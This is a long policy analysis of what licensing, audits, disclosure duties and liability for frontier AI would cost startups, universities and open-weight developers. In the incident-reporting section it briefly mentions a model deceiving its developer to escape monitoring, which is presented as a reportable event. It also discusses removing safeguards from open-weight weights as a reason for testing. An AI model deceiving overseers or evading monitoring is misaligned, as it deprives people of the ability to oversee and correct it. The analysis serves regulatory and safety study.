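Export control is the closest the United States has come to licensing frontier models. The Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but did not cover open-weight models (Wiley, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, 2025). Commerce would presume approval for exports to 18 partner countries, including Britain, Japan and Germany, and denial for exports anywhere else.

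The rule's text, in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), let companies based in the United States or a partner country receive weights without a licence almost anywhere outside Macau and countries under an American arms embargo. They had to store the weights in a facility that met certain security standards, which an incumbent with its own data centres could probably do more easily than a startup renting space.

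The heaviest burden fell on developers elsewhere. An Indian startup that trained a model above the threshold on export-controlled American chips would have needed a licence to send the weights to a customer in Brazil, and the Commerce Department would have refused the application by default. OpenAI could have served the same customer over the internet from a server in Texas without exporting its weights.

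It seems odd that Commerce controlled closed weights but not open ones, which anyone in an embargoed country can download. The reason may be that an export licence suits a transfer from one company to another, while a public release has no particular recipient for officials to check. The exemption spared the developers who would have found a licence hardest to get. A release licence with the same exemption would do little about the models that are hardest to withdraw, and might encourage a company to publish its weights to avoid the review.

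Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On May 13, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. GAO found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that, as of May 2026, the department had taken none of the steps needed to formally repeal the rule, which was still legally in effect.

The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule, partly because the government has five years to bring a case. This checking is a bigger burden for a startup with one lawyer than for Google. Because Commerce halted the rule before its main deadline, it provides almost no evidence about how long reviews of model weights would take or how many applicants would fail.

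### Open weights and academic labs

A regulator can license a closed model cautiously by allowing its release to a thousand customers, watching what happens, and revoking the licence if something goes wrong. But once a developer has published a model's weights, revoking the licence does not affect the copies on other people's computers.

Suppose officials see a 5% chance that a model will cause $1 billion of harm a month. If the model is closed, the developer can shut it down after one month, so the expected harm is $50 million. If it is open, copies might keep causing harm for two years, until adequate defences are in place, so the expected harm is $1.2 billion. If the model's benefits are worth $500 million either way, a sensible regulator would license the closed version and refuse the open one.

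A release licence is hardest on open-weight developers, even when officials have nothing against them. The regulator has to consider everything anyone might later do to the model, including removing its safety training, and it gets only one chance to decide. It will reasonably want more evidence, which means a longer review and a lower chance of approval.

Some supporters want this result. Anderljung and colleagues quote Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, who wanted licensing partly to prevent the free sharing of sufficiently capable models. But while an American licence could stop American cloud companies from offering an unlicensed DeepSeek model, it couldn't easily stop people from downloading the weights from a server in China. It would therefore control American developers more completely than foreign ones.

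Few universities could train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, so whether academics need a licence depends mostly on how the law treats modified models. If the law counts the computation used to train the original model, a student who fine-tunes a large open-weight model for half an hour has produced a frontier model and would need permission to publish it. The export rule took this approach to foreign-made models, covering any that a developer had altered through fine-tuning or quantization (storing the weights with less precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware).

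The government could also require a licence just to hold the weights. It already makes most people who possess certain dangerous germs and toxins register, undergo security checks and submit to inspections. Universities do research under those rules, so a similar licence for weights need not end academic work. But a computer science department that downloads forty models a year does not expect to need locked rooms and inspectors, as a laboratory that handles anthrax does.

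### Why supporters still want a licence

Anderljung and colleagues argue that fines come too late if a model could help someone kill thousands of people. A licence lets the government check the developer's precautions first. They also want oversight of training, because someone could steal a model before its release, and because companies use new models internally long before they sell them.

"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) proposes narrower licensing than critics sometimes suggest. It would reserve licences for the most dangerous activities, where other methods seem inadequate, and it says that licensing the models that existed then could be excessive. That caution fits Circular A-4's requirement that a control on entry be indispensable. Contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which could gain from licensing, but the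 paper also warns that regulation can strengthen incumbents. It calls for the government to resist this actively and suggests subsidies for smaller organisations.

The argument about timing has become more common since then. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, points out that insurance and compensation funds work only if someone can pay for the harm afterwards, and nobody could after a large enough catastrophe. It calls for licences, independent tests and a legal power to halt development. This is a strong argument for acting before the harm occurs, but licensing is only one way to do that.

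Senators have considered letting the government block releases instead of requiring licences. In September 2026, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government stop the release of certain models it judged unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays Reuters reporting. Developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text. If companies could release models unless officials objected, most developers would avoid the compulsory wait that makes a licence so expensive, but the regulator would have to spot a dangerous model in time. A startup might still ask for clearance voluntarily if its investors feared a block.

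Supporters also argue that licensing could help entrants compete, because a government licence could reassure customers who would otherwise avoid an unknown company. In the earlier example, the 90-day review and the paperwork cost the startup $25 million, which it would recover if the licence raised its sales by about 11%.

Some evidence for this comes from medical devices. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared Europe with the United States, which requires more testing before a device goes on sale. The extra testing made entry slower and more expensive, but it also helped buyers learn which products were good. In their model, American policy was about as strict as it should have been, and Europe would have gained from more testing.

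The FDA's review helps a hospital judge whether a stent works. From a licence aimed at catastrophes, the hospital would learn that an AI model is unlikely to help terrorists, but not whether it gets drug doses right. The licence would reassure a bank more if it also covered the developer's protection against hackers. A voluntary certificate could reassure customers just as well without keeping uncertified startups off the market, but the most careless developers could decline to apply.

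## What mandatory testing and audits would cost entrants

Under a testing requirement, a developer can release its model without an official's permission but must still produce evidence about it, which costs money even if the model turns out to be harmless. A test measures what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit a flaw in a program. An audit checks whether a company follows the safety practices it says it follows. Some audits include tests, while others consist of reading documents and interviewing staff.

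### What a developer pays for

Running a test is cheap. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of $163 to run one AI agent (a model that carries out tasks in many steps) through SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair problems, and about $800 for eight such benchmarks. The price depends heavily on the model. One task cost 8 cents with DeepSeek R1 and $32 with the most expensive version of Claude Opus 4.1. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that a single pass through a harder benchmark cost more than $2,200 for one frontier model.

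Safety testers need many passes because they have to try several versions of a model and its answers vary from one pass to the next. Fifty passes through the $800 set would cost $40,000. Thirty passes through each of twenty benchmarks, at $2,200 a pass, would cost about $1.3 million. These benchmarks measure ordinary skills, so their prices are only a rough guide to the cost of testing for dangerous ones.

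Writing the tests costs more, and the cost grows as models improve. Suppose an evaluator measures how hard each task is by paying three experts $150 an hour each to attempt it. A hundred two-hour tasks cost $90,000. Once models can do those easily, the evaluator needs harder ones, and a hundred forty-hour tasks cost $1.8 million. The leading company needs the new tasks first, so a startup six months behind could save money by reusing them, but only if the leader or its evaluator shares them.

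*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a limited outside audit of one system would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and take a few weeks to a few months. The auditor would take much of what the company said on trust. A deeper audit, using internal documents and interviews across the company, might cost $1 million or more. An audit with continuous access could cost several million dollars a year, though the most demanding audits of this kind are not yet feasible. The paper attaches "very high uncertainty" to all these figures.

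The table applies these prices to the startup from earlier sections, which spends $200 million on training and $5 million a month on staff and chips. Only the audit row uses a published estimate directly, and the other rows are illustrative assumptions.

| Part of the duty | Cost for one model | Assumption or source | When the developer pays again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building tests | $1.3–3.8 million | Three to five specialists for a year at $400,000 each, plus the experts' attempts | As models become more capable |
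| Computing power for tests | $40,000–$1.3 million | The passes described above | For each model and major update |
| Outside audit | $300,000–$1 million | Brundage and colleagues | For each audit |
| Secure facility | $1–2 million | A locked site, isolated computers and two security staff | Every year, for any number of models |
| Fixing failures | $2.3–9.2 million | Two to eight weeks of staff and chips | After each serious failure |

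If the model passes, the startup pays between $2.6 million and $8.1 million, or 1% to 4% of its training cost. An incumbent that spread the cost of the tests and the secure facility over five models would pay between $0.8 million and $3.5 million for each. The startup is at a disadvantage, but it would still train the model, because it expected to earn $40 million more than the training cost. For a developer with a $5 million training budget, like the one DeepSeek reported for V3, even $2.6 million is about half the cost of training.

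A failed test can easily cost more than everything else in the table, because the repairs also delay the startup's first sales.

Updates can add to the cost by requiring new audits. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, for instance if the company gives the model a new tool or relaxes a filter. There is no agreement on which changes should trigger a new audit. If every monthly update needed a $300,000 audit, the startup would pay $3.6 million a year. Running automatic tests after small changes and repeating the audit only after large ones would cost much less.

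### The new state laws

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. California and New York do not require them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that New York's legislature included a similar duty in its RAISE Act, but that negotiators removed it under heavy industry influence.

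Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before, so most startups would pay nothing. Each covered developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

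The auditor checks whether the developer has published the required safety information and followed its own safety framework. The Act doesn't require any particular test. A company that promises twenty kinds of test therefore gives its auditor more to check than one that promises five, and probably pays more. This gives companies a reason to promise less, although every framework must cover ten subjects, including cybersecurity and how the company decides whether to release a model.

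A company with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on a $1 million audit. It would also pay a pro rata share of what the state spends on administering the law. The Act doesn't say whether that means equal shares or shares based on size. Equal shares would take a larger percentage of revenue from a company that had just crossed the threshold than from Google.

California's SB 813 is much weaker than the early proposal to certify developers and protect them in lawsuits. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to publish criteria for approving "independent verification organizations" by January 1, 2028. Developers don't have to hire one, and in a lawsuit an audit is relevant but not conclusive. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. Verification could still become a requirement in practice if banks and hospitals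 bought only from developers that had used an approved verifier.

A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. It requires California to open a public registry by January 1, 2029, and from then on auditors must register and pay an annual fee to carry out any audit the law covers (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules, which may help large accounting firms enter the business.

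The state agency expected an earlier version of the programme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If fees covered the full cost and only twenty auditors registered, each would owe $250,000 to $500,000 a year, and developers would ultimately pay much of it. With two hundred auditors, the fee would be $25,000 to $50,000.

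### Too few evaluators

Nobody has published a reliable count of the people who can audit a frontier developer, but the pool is small. Suppose there are six qualified teams and a thorough audit takes one team three months. Together, the teams can finish 24 audits a year. If four incumbents each release five models a year, they need 20 of those audits. Ten entrants with one model each would then compete for the other four.

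The entrants that missed out could lose far more by waiting than they would pay for the audit. In the licensing example, a 90-day wait cost the startup $23 million, 23 times the price of a $1 million audit. A rule that requires an audit before release can delay entrants as much as a licence does, even though no official has to approve the release. Illinois avoids this delay because its audit is annual and developers can release models between audits.

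Incumbents are likely to secure auditors before entrants do. The six companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December 2026, a year before the Illinois duty begins. An auditor that already knows Google's systems can review its next model faster than a new client's, and has good reason to prioritize a client that will return every year.

The laboratories' pledges on embedded evaluators could occupy more specialists. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as ANI reported. Brundage and colleagues describe embedded auditors with about the same access to information as employees, an arrangement that American regulators already use at the largest banks and at nuclear plants. If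 this arrangement cost $5 million a year, OpenAI would spend about 0.02% of the $25 billion annualised revenue it had reached by March, while the startup would spend about 2% of the $240 million it hoped to earn from its model. The pledges bind only the companies that made them, but they could become the standard that customers or Congress expect of everyone.

Rules on independence reduce the supply of auditors further. Many experts hold shares in the companies they would audit and can't easily sell them while those companies are private. Other industries treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees as a threat to the auditor's independence. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven equal clients to stay under 15%, but only about four companies are at the frontier. An auditor might therefore welcome startups as clients, or it could earn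 most of its money from other work, as the big accounting firms do.

Auditors may also refuse to audit the riskiest models, because one lawsuit over a frontier model could cost them far more than the audit fee. Brundage and colleagues suggest carefully limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice. Without that protection, an open-weight startup might struggle to find an auditor at any price.

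The shortage should ease as auditors train more people, so a long period between passing a law and enforcing it would help entrants. A regulator could also reserve audit slots for new developers, or let a company test its own model and release it if no qualified auditor could start within 60 days. Self-testing would limit the delay but provide weaker evidence about safety.

### What happened after Sarbanes-Oxley

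Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 offers evidence on what compulsory audits cost small companies. Managers of listed companies must assess their own financial controls, and at larger companies an outside auditor must also report on those controls. In Illinois's audit, too, an outsider examines a company's internal controls.

Peter Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared companies with just over $75 million of publicly held shares to similar companies just under that threshold, for which compliance was delayed. He found that compliance roughly doubled audit fees and that the rule, on balance, reduced the market value of small companies.

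GAO reported in 2006 that complying companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents at companies worth more than $1 billion. Small companies would have paid a larger share of their revenue even without section 404, since every audit has fixed costs, so Iliev's comparison is the better measure of the rule's effect.

Costs fell after regulators told companies and auditors in 2007 to concentrate on the controls most likely to let through a serious error. In a 2009 survey by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the average annual cost of compliance for companies that needed the auditor's report fell from $2.87 million before the change to $2.33 million after it. GAO (2025) found that companies losing their exemption from the auditor's report saw a median rise in audit fees of $219,000, or 13%. The first AI audits may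 similarly cost more than later ones, particularly if nobody has told auditors what to look for.

*Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates that small companies exempt from the auditor's report on internal controls saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014 but lost $719 million in earnings because they left weak controls unrepaired. The earnings figure is less certain because it depends on how those companies would have performed with better controls. If an AI developer skips an audit and misses a serious flaw, most of the harm could fall on people outside the company, so the developer's lost earnings would understate it.

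### Testing a model that anyone can change

Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters on dangerous requests and train it to stop refusing them. A useful test of an open-weight model therefore has to measure what it can do after a determined person has tried to remove its safeguards.

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, and outside experts reviewed the work. The computing cost of such tests need not be large. Fifty attempts to remove a model's safeguards, at an assumed $10,000 of computing power each, would cost $500,000, though attempts on the largest models could cost much more.

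Failing the test is the greater danger for an open-weight developer. Suppose two companies train models that are equally good at designing viruses. The closed developer may be able to pass by adding a filter, which takes a few weeks. The open-weight developer can't rely on a filter, so it may have to remove the dangerous material from its training data and retrain the model, which would cost another $200 million.

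Removing the material before training is much cheaper. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered biological-weapons material out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering used less than 1% of the training compute, and the models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material. They could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, and the method may work less well on much larger models. But a regulator that published its tests before training began could save some developers from an extremely expensive failure.

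Testing after release does less good when the weights are public, because a corrected version doesn't replace the copies people already have. Quarterly retesting would cost open-weight and closed developers about the same, but it would improve public safety mainly when the developer is closed. For open weights, it makes more sense to require thorough testing before release, then warnings and corrected versions when someone finds a problem.

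### Universities as developers and evaluators

The Illinois Act has no exemption for universities. If Stanford trained a model above the threshold, it would need an annual audit, because its total revenue is far above $500 million. A startup with $2 billion from investors but $90 million in revenue would not need one. The Act defines a developer as a person or nongovernmental organisation, so a state university such as the University of Washington would probably not be covered.

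Few universities train models that large, so a federal rule covering modified models would affect them much more. A $300,000 audit would more than double the cost of a $200,000 fine-tuning project. Even the tests can strain the budget of a small group that wants to compare many models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the average price of running SWE-bench Verified had stayed roughly constant, but for some models it had reached thousands of dollars.

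Academics may be more important as evaluators. Universities employ many people with the right technical skills, and Brundage and colleagues suggest giving graduate students, professors and postdoctoral researchers extra training to take part in audits. California's SB 813 lets academic institutions apply to become approved verifiers. But a university group that did one audit a year would find a large registration fee hard to justify, and a professor whose laboratory depends on a company's donations might not be independent enough to audit that company.

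Secrecy could also deter researchers. In Illinois, a developer may require auditors to work at its offices and may restrict their notes and copies. These restrictions protect the company's secrets but leave academics with little to publish.

### Tests that the government runs or shares

Many of these costs would fall if the government built the tests and let every developer use them. If ten developers would each spend $2 million building similar tests, a shared set costing $4 million would save the country $16 million. If every model needed its own tests, having the government build them would only shift the cost from developers to taxpayers. That could still help competition, because startups would no longer have to recover the cost from their sales.

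The strongest case is for secure facilities, which a developer producing one model a year would rarely use. Government institutes in the United States and Britain have already run pilot tests with companies. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have also tried software that lets an evaluator test a model without either side revealing its secrets, though only on small models that were not in commercial use.

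A shared test has weaknesses that ten separate tests would not have. Developers could train their models to pass it, and a mistake in it would affect every model. The government would also have to compete with OpenAI and Google for the specialists who run it. If it hired too few, startups would wait months for their free tests. A startup that spends $5 million a month on staff and chips would lose a $4 million saving on testing after about 24 days in the queue.

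## What disclosure duties would cost entrants

A disclosure duty requires a developer to tell the public or the government about its model, but not to wait for a licence or an auditor. This is the main reason disclosure is usually the cheapest of the four options for a startup. The expense still depends on what must be disclosed, because a developer can list a model's languages in an afternoon but may need months to write a full account of its dangers.

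Three sets of rules are the best guides to what a federal duty might look like. California's SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments in March 2026 removed its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and brought most of the rest into line with California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In Europe, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones.

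### Four kinds of report

| Report | Who would usually write it | How often | What rivals learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Safety staff and lawyers, with approval from senior managers | Once, then a review every year | How the developer tests its models and responds to danger |
| Published model report | The team that trained and tested the model | At each release or substantial change | The model's uses and limits, and sometimes a summary of its risks |
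| Confidential report to government | Safety and security staff | Every three months in the two states; at release and after important changes in the EU | Nothing, unless it leaks |
| Incident report | Security staff and lawyers | After each serious incident | Very little, because officials publish only anonymous totals, if anything |

In California and New York, only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to write the framework, which must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a capability is dangerous and how it protects unreleased weights. A smaller developer of a frontier model publishes a much shorter model report, which gives the developer's website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments.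 A model card (the document that many companies already publish with a new model) is enough if it contains the required information.

The quarterly reports also apply only to large developers, and summarise the risks of using a model inside the company. A California developer may choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state, but a New York developer needs the regulator's agreement to do so.

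Europe's confidential model report requires much more disclosure. The developer gives the EU's AI Office the results of every relevant safety test, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, and a general description of its plans to improve the model over the next six months. For its most capable models, the developer must usually update the report at least every six months. It may have to publish a summary, but can leave out sensitive commercial information.

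### The price of writing and the price of safety work

The Commerce Department's 2024 reporting proposal would have cost each developer about $50,000 a year, based on the department's estimate of the hours required. That figure covers answering the government's questions, but not running the tests that some of those questions were about.

A disclosure duty like those in the state laws might cost more. Suppose a startup spends 1,000 hours writing its first framework, 400 on a model report with risk summaries, 160 on four quarterly reports and 200 on preparing to report incidents. At $150 an hour, the 1,760 hours cost $264,000. That is about 0.13% of the $200 million the startup spends on training. A 90-day licensing review would cost the startup nearly ninety times as much as these disclosures. Under the two state laws it would pay less than $264,000, because its revenue is below $500 million.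 If the short model report took 20 hours, it would cost $3,000.

Including the safety work would add far more to the estimate. The testing and audit costs in the previous section came to between $2.6 million and $8.1 million for a model that passed, about ten to thirty times the cost of writing the documents. Two analysts who agree on how long the documents take to write could therefore differ by millions of dollars on the cost of the same disclosure law if only one of them counts the safety work.

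The right figure depends on what the developer would have done without the law. California's legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so their added cost is mostly editing. A new company without a framework has to write one. If it has done no safety tests, it may also feel obliged to run some first to avoid publishing an embarrassing document. An agency should count those tests as a cost of the law and the harm they prevent as a benefit.

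The European code is only partly a disclosure rule, since its signers also promise not to sell a model until they have fully assessed its risks and found them acceptable. Counting only the hours spent on reports would badly understate the cost of complying.

Startups can save some of the writing time by borrowing from the *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a free draft published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The draft is based mainly on the European code and partly on SB 53. In Europe, signing the code also takes less work than proving compliance another way, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Under the code's own terms, however, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

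### Promises that become enforceable

Copying another company's framework costs little, but carrying it out costs more. In both states, a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine, even if no law required it to make the promise it broke.

A company that has just passed $500 million in revenue might promise in its framework that three outside teams will test every model. If one team then cancels and can't be replaced for two months, the company has three choices. It can wait, which would cost $10 million if it spends $5 million a month on staff and chips. It can release the model anyway and risk a fine of up to $1 million. Or it can change the framework to require two teams, then publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

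Changing the framework is probably the cheapest option, so the law binds companies less tightly than "enforceable" suggests. It mainly stops them from abandoning a promise without telling anyone. That still favours incumbents somewhat, because a company with spare staff can keep more of its promises and has to make fewer awkward announcements to its customers.

### Trade secrets

California and New York let developers remove trade secrets from published documents if they describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Both states also exempt incident reports and the quarterly risk summaries from public-records requests.

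The European report contains more information that a rival would want. It should describe to the AI Office any important change in the risks from AI. The code's examples of such changes include new model designs that greatly improve efficiency and better ways to train a model across scattered computers. EU law requires officials to keep commercial secrets confidential, but hackers and careless employees can still expose them.

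Suppose the startup's expected profit of $40 million depends entirely on one such training method. If reporting the method creates a 1% chance of a leak that wipes out the profit, the expected loss is $400,000, more than the $264,000 spent on writing. The 1% is only an illustration, and the startup's own staff may be more likely to leak the method than the AI Office is. A similar leak would hurt Google less because it has many other methods and an established business.

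Followers might gain if the leaders' secrets leaked. If OpenAI found a way to halve its training costs, a startup that learned the method could use it without paying for the research. Prices might then fall, but OpenAI would have less reason to invest in the next improvement. A regulator shouldn't count the followers' gain as a benefit of disclosure, partly because the same leak could help someone build a dangerous model.

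A regulator can avoid much of the problem by asking only for information it will use. Officials need test results to judge whether a model can help make a biological weapon, but they rarely need to know how the developer trained it so cheaply.

### Several governments, several forms

A developer covered by both state laws need not write two separate sets of documents. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the frameworks and model reports that the two states require as identical. The legal texts have one small difference. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the amended act published by the New York State Senate requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" it. A framework detailed enough for New York should therefore satisfy California too.

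Incident reports differ more.

| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the report goes | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office, and national authorities where relevant |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline |
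| Later reports | Optional corrections | Optional corrections | Updates every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |

The definitions of a reportable incident matter as much as the deadlines. If someone steals a model's weights, the European code calls for a report within five days. Under the state laws, the theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or some other listed harm. But a developer must tell both states if its model deceives it to escape monitoring in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. A startup's only lawyer may have to compare these definitions while the engineers are still trying to find out what happened.

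The European Commission has also issued its own form for reporting serious incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Within the US, a federal incident-reporting rule could reduce the duplication. Both state laws let a developer follow such a rule instead if the state has approved it as at least equivalent, though New York would still require copies. New York's regulator can also add reporting requirements, so the two state laws could diverge again.

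Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), large developers may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the past five years. This is closer to registration than licensing, since the developer files information but doesn't have to prove that its model is safe. The list may still be sensitive for a startup whose investors prefer to stay anonymous.

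### Fines that ignore size

California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. New York can fine it up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Both states scale fines to the severity of the violation, but neither cap depends on the company's size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.004% for one that earns $25 billion.

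Neither company would be in financial trouble, and the larger one might hardly notice. The fines apply only to large developers, so a startup below the revenue threshold that reported an incident late would break the law but wouldn't owe a fine. If Congress copied the fines without the threshold, a single $1 million fine would take a tenth of the annual revenue of a startup with $10 million in sales.

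The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs accepts that fining every firm the same amount can be appropriate when a violation does equal harm whatever the firm's size. If a startup hides the theft of a model that can design viruses, the public is in as much danger as if Google had hidden it. For a first minor mistake, such as a late list of supported languages, a regulator could reasonably issue a warning instead. That would remove most of the risk for a careful small company without lowering the penalty for concealing a disaster.

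### Do the reports help buyers or rivals?

Published results from a common safety test could help an unknown startup win customers. Nutrition labels, an example OIRA gives, similarly let shoppers choose food by its contents, and they work because they all measure the same things in the same units.

Buyers can't yet use frontier AI reports to compare suppliers. Under the state laws, each developer chooses its own tests and decides what level of capability is dangerous. One company might report that its model completed 30 of 50 biology tasks, and another might call its model's biological risk "moderate". A bank choosing between them can't tell which model is safer. It also wants to know whether the supplier will protect its data, but the cybersecurity section of a state framework is about protecting the developer's unreleased weights.

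Other developers can make better use of the reports because they have specialists who understand the tests. An entrant can lower its costs by copying a good testing method instead of inventing one. This sharing seems mostly good for competition, because it doesn't reveal prices or how to build a model.

Forecasts are more worrying. The European framework includes a developer's estimates of when its models will reach a new level of risk, and the code lets companies use estimates they produced together. These forecasts could help the AI Office prepare. But if the four leading companies knew that none of them expected a major advance for a year, each could spend less trying to beat the others. A government could collect each company's forecast separately and share only a combined estimate.

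The current public reports are written for officials and safety researchers, and they probably have little effect on competition. A one-page table of results from standard tests would help buyers and startups more. The startup in the earlier example doesn't have to publish its risk results in California, but not publishing them might make a hospital nervous. Full reports would cost it $264,000, which it would recover if they raised its expected earnings of $240 million by 0.11%.

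### Open-weight developers and academics

Disclosure suits open-weight developers better than most other duties do. They have already published the model, and many also publish a technical paper, so they have fewer secrets to lose and have done much of the writing. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that the EU exempts free, open-source models from the code's general documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

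Incident reports are harder for open-weight developers, because they can't see what people do with copies of their models. The state deadlines partly allow for this. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. A developer that first learns of an attack from a newspaper six months later would still have time to report it.

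Under the European code, developers are expected to look for incidents, but they can use methods that don't involve watching every user, such as reading police and media reports and giving people a way to report problems. Small companies can ask the AI Office for help with monitoring. A full incident report should describe the prompts that led to the harm, but an open-weight developer may never obtain them, in which case it can record that they are missing. A federal reporting law without these allowances could in effect require surveillance that open-weight developers can't carry out.

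Disclosure duties would require little of academics, since few of them train models this large and New York exempts research at its accredited universities. They may gain more than they lose, because published frameworks would let them compare companies' promises with their conduct, and consistent test results over time would help them study how quickly dangerous capabilities are growing. They would learn much less from incidents, because the states keep the reports confidential and publish only anonymous summaries.

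Signers of the European code also agree to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with few safety restrictions, unless a comparably safe model is already available for study. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and follow rules on matters such as data protection and responsible disclosure. An open-weight developer can meet the access duty by publishing its model, but a startup that keeps its model closed has to pay for the computing power evaluators use. If ten research groups each used $5,000 worth, the startup would spend $50,000, though it might learn about a dangerous flaw before its customers did.

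## What liability and compulsory insurance would cost entrants

Licences, tests and reports cost a developer money before anything goes wrong, while liability costs it little until somebody is hurt and sues. A startup facing only liability can therefore release its model as soon as it is ready. Whether this helps entrants depends on how much a startup can lose in court and whether the law makes it buy insurance before release.

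Courts use two main liability rules. Under negligence, a developer pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, so the court has to decide which tests and safeguards a careful developer would have used. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. The victim must still prove that the model caused the harm and, in most product cases, that the product was defective.

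### What a judgment-proof firm can lose

A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm would have an expected harm of $10 million a year. An incumbent that could pay the whole $10 billion would treat the risk as a $10 million annual cost. A startup with $50 million in assets would go bankrupt if the harm occurred, so its expected loss would be at most $50,000 a year. Victims or taxpayers would bear the other $9.95 million. Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause.

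*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how a firm behaves when it cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. In the simplest version, a firm spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The socially best level of care minimises x + p(x) × h. A firm with assets y smaller than h minimises x + p(x) × y instead, so it takes too little care.

Suppose a $1 million safeguard would halve the risk in the example, preventing $5 million of expected harm a year. The incumbent would buy it, but the startup would not, because the safeguard would cut its expected liability by only $25,000.

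Negligence gives a firm a stronger reason to take care, because a firm that buys the safeguard escapes liability. Under strict liability, only a firm with more than $2 billion in assets would find it worthwhile to spend $1 million on the safeguard, while under negligence $1 billion would be enough. But these thresholds ignore that victims can't collect money the firm has already spent on safety. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care costs money instead of effort, strict liability produces more care than negligence does. Most AI safety work costs money, so it isn't clear which rule would make a startup more careful.

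A judgment-proof startup may also enter the market when it shouldn't. For example, it would release a model that earned $1 million a year and caused $10 million of expected harm, which would add a competitor but leave society worse off.

The $50,000 figure probably understates what the startup's owners have at stake. If investors value the company at $1 billion, a disaster costs them $1 billion, and their expected loss is $1 million a year, which is still a tenth of the expected harm. Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, note that people usually accept the resulting excess risk so that companies can raise capital. Making shareholders pay for the rest of the harm would remove the startup's advantage, but it would also deter the investors it needs.

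### Why size can still be an advantage

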